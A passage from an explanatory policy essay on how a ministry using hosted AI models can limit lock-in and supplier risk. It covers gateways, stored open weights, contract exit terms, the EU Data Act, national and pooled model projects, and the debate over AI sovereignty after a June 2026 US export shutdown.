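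A second supplier is little help if it depends on the same things as the first. Two American developers may use the same cloud company, and one government could order both to stop serving foreign customers. The second supplier's model may also make the same mistakes. If budgets are tight, a standby that has gone unused for years is an obvious thing to cut.

### A common interface

The ministry can also put a small program, often called a gateway, between its applications and the models. Every application sends requests to the gateway in one format, and the gateway translates them for whichever model the ministry has chosen. Programmers would then redirect the 36 applications on the hosted service by changing the gateway's settings instead of editing each application.

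*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, recommends open and interoperable systems to protect against lock-in. To follow this advice, the ministry would need programmers to update the gateway whenever a developer changes its request format. If only one developer's model offered a useful feature, the ministry would have to do without it or let an application bypass the gateway. After enough of these exceptions, the common interface would no longer protect much against lock-in.

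The ministry would still have to retest its applications on the new model, and a fault in the gateway could stop all of them at once.

### Test sets and fine-tuning data

With its own test letters and fine-tuning examples, the ministry can judge a new model and train a new derivative. The files cost almost nothing to store, but staff have to label the letters, protect patients' privacy and update the answers when medical practice changes. If two clerks each spent a tenth of their time on this, it would take a fifth of one clerk's working year in total.

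Owning the data is not always enough. If a contractor created the test set, the contract has to give the ministry both a copy and the right to use it with another supplier. Fine-tuning examples that the ministry wrote with the hosted model may also be a problem, because developers' terms often forbid using a model's output to train a competing one. A program that sorts referral letters probably doesn't compete with a general model, but the ministry should settle this before it needs the data.

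### A stored copy of open weights

A user who stores a copy of an open-weight model can keep running that version even if the developer withdraws it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive.

Running it costs much more. The ministry would need machines with over 140 gigabytes of suitable memory, or a cloud company willing to rent them at short notice. It would also have to store the matching software, including the program that turns text into numbers for the model. An untested copy may fail on the day the ministry needs it, and even a working copy gradually falls behind newer models and keeps any flaws that its developer has since corrected. A stored copy is best suited to narrow tasks where an older model is good enough.

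### Contract terms on exit and notice

A contract can require a supplier to give a year's notice before it retires a model, hand over the ministry's data and logs in a usable format, limit price rises on renewal, and help with the move at an agreed rate. These terms give the ministry time to prepare and limit what the supplier can charge a customer who is slow to leave. Suppliers may want something in return. If a year's notice added 2 per cent to the fee, the ministry would pay 200,000 a year for it.

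Such terms give the most protection against a supplier's own commercial decisions. They give less if the supplier goes bankrupt, and they cannot override an export order. A clause promising a year's notice would not have kept Anthropic's models running in June 2026. At most, the ministry might have recovered some of its fees.

### The EU Data Act

Customers in the European Union also have a legal right to switch providers. The Data Act's switching rules, which took effect on 12 September 2025, cover cloud and similar services wherever the provider is based. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice, and normally has another 30 days to complete the move. It can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge no more for switching than it costs them,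 and after that they cannot charge for it.

The Act's definition of these services probably covers a hosted AI model, but the benefits for the model's customers are limited. Providers of basic computing and storage must help customers reach a comparable level of service elsewhere. Providers of more finished services only have to offer open interfaces and export the customer's data in a common format. The export does not include the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property, so a ministry could retrieve its prompts and training examples but probably not the parameters of a model it had fine-tuned on the developer's service.

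The rules also let providers charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and they exempt some custom-built services from some of the duties. A customer that uses two providers side by side may still have to pay to move data between them, which makes keeping a working second supplier slightly more expensive.

The Data Act would not reduce the ministry's estimate of 14.9 million, because none of that sum is a charge for switching. The law makes it harder for a provider to obstruct an adopter that wants to leave, but the adopter still has to do the work of switching.

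### National models

Some governments want to avoid the problem by building their own AI. A national model can serve a language that foreign developers neglect. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) notes that existing systems work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai and Punjabi than in English, which gives speakers of those languages a reason to build their own datasets. A national developer also answers to local law, so a government can more easily order an inspection or a repair.

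The main objection is cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published at Oxford, argues that separate national efforts duplicate expensive infrastructure and still fall behind the leading models. It cites projections that the computing for a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the machines for it will cost $20.6 billion.

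Calling a model national also doesn't guarantee that the country controls it, since it may run on Nvidia chips or start from the parameters of Llama or Qwen. Song and colleagues warn that foreign companies now sell "sovereignty as a service", offering local data centres and legal safeguards that can look like independence while deepening a country's reliance on the seller.

### Pooled development by middle powers

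Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies build leading models together. They argue that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can share that cost and then each run the finished model on their own machines. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the proposal, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

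The proposal cites European plans for five large computing centres, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027, and gives CERN and Airbus as examples of successful cooperation. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many the project could easily hire, since a Canadian who has settled in California would count towards the 87.

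*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June 2026 shutdown, puts the cost far higher, at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million advanced chips, roughly six times as many as the five European centres would have, and the data centres to house them. The estimate is larger partly because it includes years of experiments and researchers' everyday computing, not just a final training run. Abecassis and colleagues hope that clever methods and a narrower focus will reduce the need for computing, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the leading models for less money. Leicht doubts this and thinks the published training costs of Chinese models are misleading, but admits that the $500 billion estimate could be far off.

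The political obstacles could be as difficult as the financial ones. The United States could offer one member data centres and easier access to chips if it left the project, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Leicht suggests making members commit most of their money and equipment in advance, in a form they can't withdraw.

A small country might gain less than the founders would. In Leicht's plan, governments outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. Their ministries would still be adopting a model that others control, so they would need the same tests and exit terms as before. They might, however, prefer a consortium of several governments to a single foreign company.

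### Reliance on open weights

A government could instead rely on models that anyone can download, which costs little and lets its own engineers examine and alter the parameters. Abecassis and colleagues accept that such models may be adequate for many commercial uses, but give reasons not to base a national strategy on them. Open models generally trail the best closed ones by more than six months, although the gap is only about three months for some abilities. Some licences restrict military and other sensitive uses. And as models become more dangerous, governments may stop developers from publishing the strongest ones, which could widen the gap.

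These objections matter most for defence and for industries that compete on having the best AI. A ministry that sorts referral letters can probably manage with a model six months behind, especially if it has tested the model thoroughly on its own letters. It would be more vulnerable if developers stopped publishing models altogether. Its stored copy would keep working, but nobody would supply a better one.

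### The dispute over AI sovereignty

People use the term "AI sovereignty" for different goals. Frazier distinguishes a strong form, in which every layer of the stack is domestic, from a weak form that leaves some layers to trusted allies.

Song and colleagues think strong sovereignty is out of reach for almost every country, and they count only 32 with data centres built for AI. In their view, a government has to balance control over its systems, access to the best models, and policies that fit together, because it cannot maximise all three. They favour keeping enough computing at home for critical services and negotiating good access to foreign models for the rest. The paper is a useful guide to these choices, but the institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud services to governments.

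Frazier objects that strong sovereignty could be dangerous even if countries achieved it. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security will tend to fund weapons and intelligence before health or climate research, and will share less with one another. Each country's defensive measures will also give its rivals a reason to respond. Frazier fears that open-source projects will lose money and talent to closed national laboratories. This has not happened so far. Open-weight models, many of them from Chinese companies, have spread quickly since the essay appeared in April 2025. The argument is also weaker against a country that only wants a modest model for its hospitals.

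Frazier proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 per cent, into independent funds for public-interest AI. A more ambitious idea is an agreement under which countries share technology by default and must justify any restriction. It might have helped foreign customers in June 2026, but it would require the United States to accept limits on its power to act quickly.

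Some writers defend dependence on an ally's stack as the best available choice. The adopter gets better models sooner, and for less than building its own would cost, while a country that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. The United Arab Emirates chose such dependence, accepting American export controls and limits on its work with China in exchange for advanced chips. Even Leicht, who sets out the plan for a rival project, says that access deals and mutual dependence with the United States are still "our best shot". If America also relied on its allies for something it could not easily replace, such as chipmaking equipment, it would have more reason to consult them.

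The American controls of June 2026 are the strongest evidence against this view. In Leicht's account, the government was pursuing a domestic security aim and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. A deal protects an ally only if officials remember it when they act in a hurry. Defenders can reply that the controls lasted only 18 days, and that no realistic national project could have produced an equivalent model by then or for years afterwards. Both points are fair, and they suggest that an ally's stack is better suited to work that can tolerate a three-week interruption.

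There is little public evidence that foreign governments changed course because of the shutdown. Leicht describes fear among American allies and some attempts to protest or negotiate, but no new policies. Qatar later increased its reliance on American technology with its chip agreement. The United States made the clearest reversal by lifting its own order, although its November chip rule shows that it has not given up export controls. Other governments may have begun to look for second suppliers or change their contracts, but this takes months and they have little reason to announce it.
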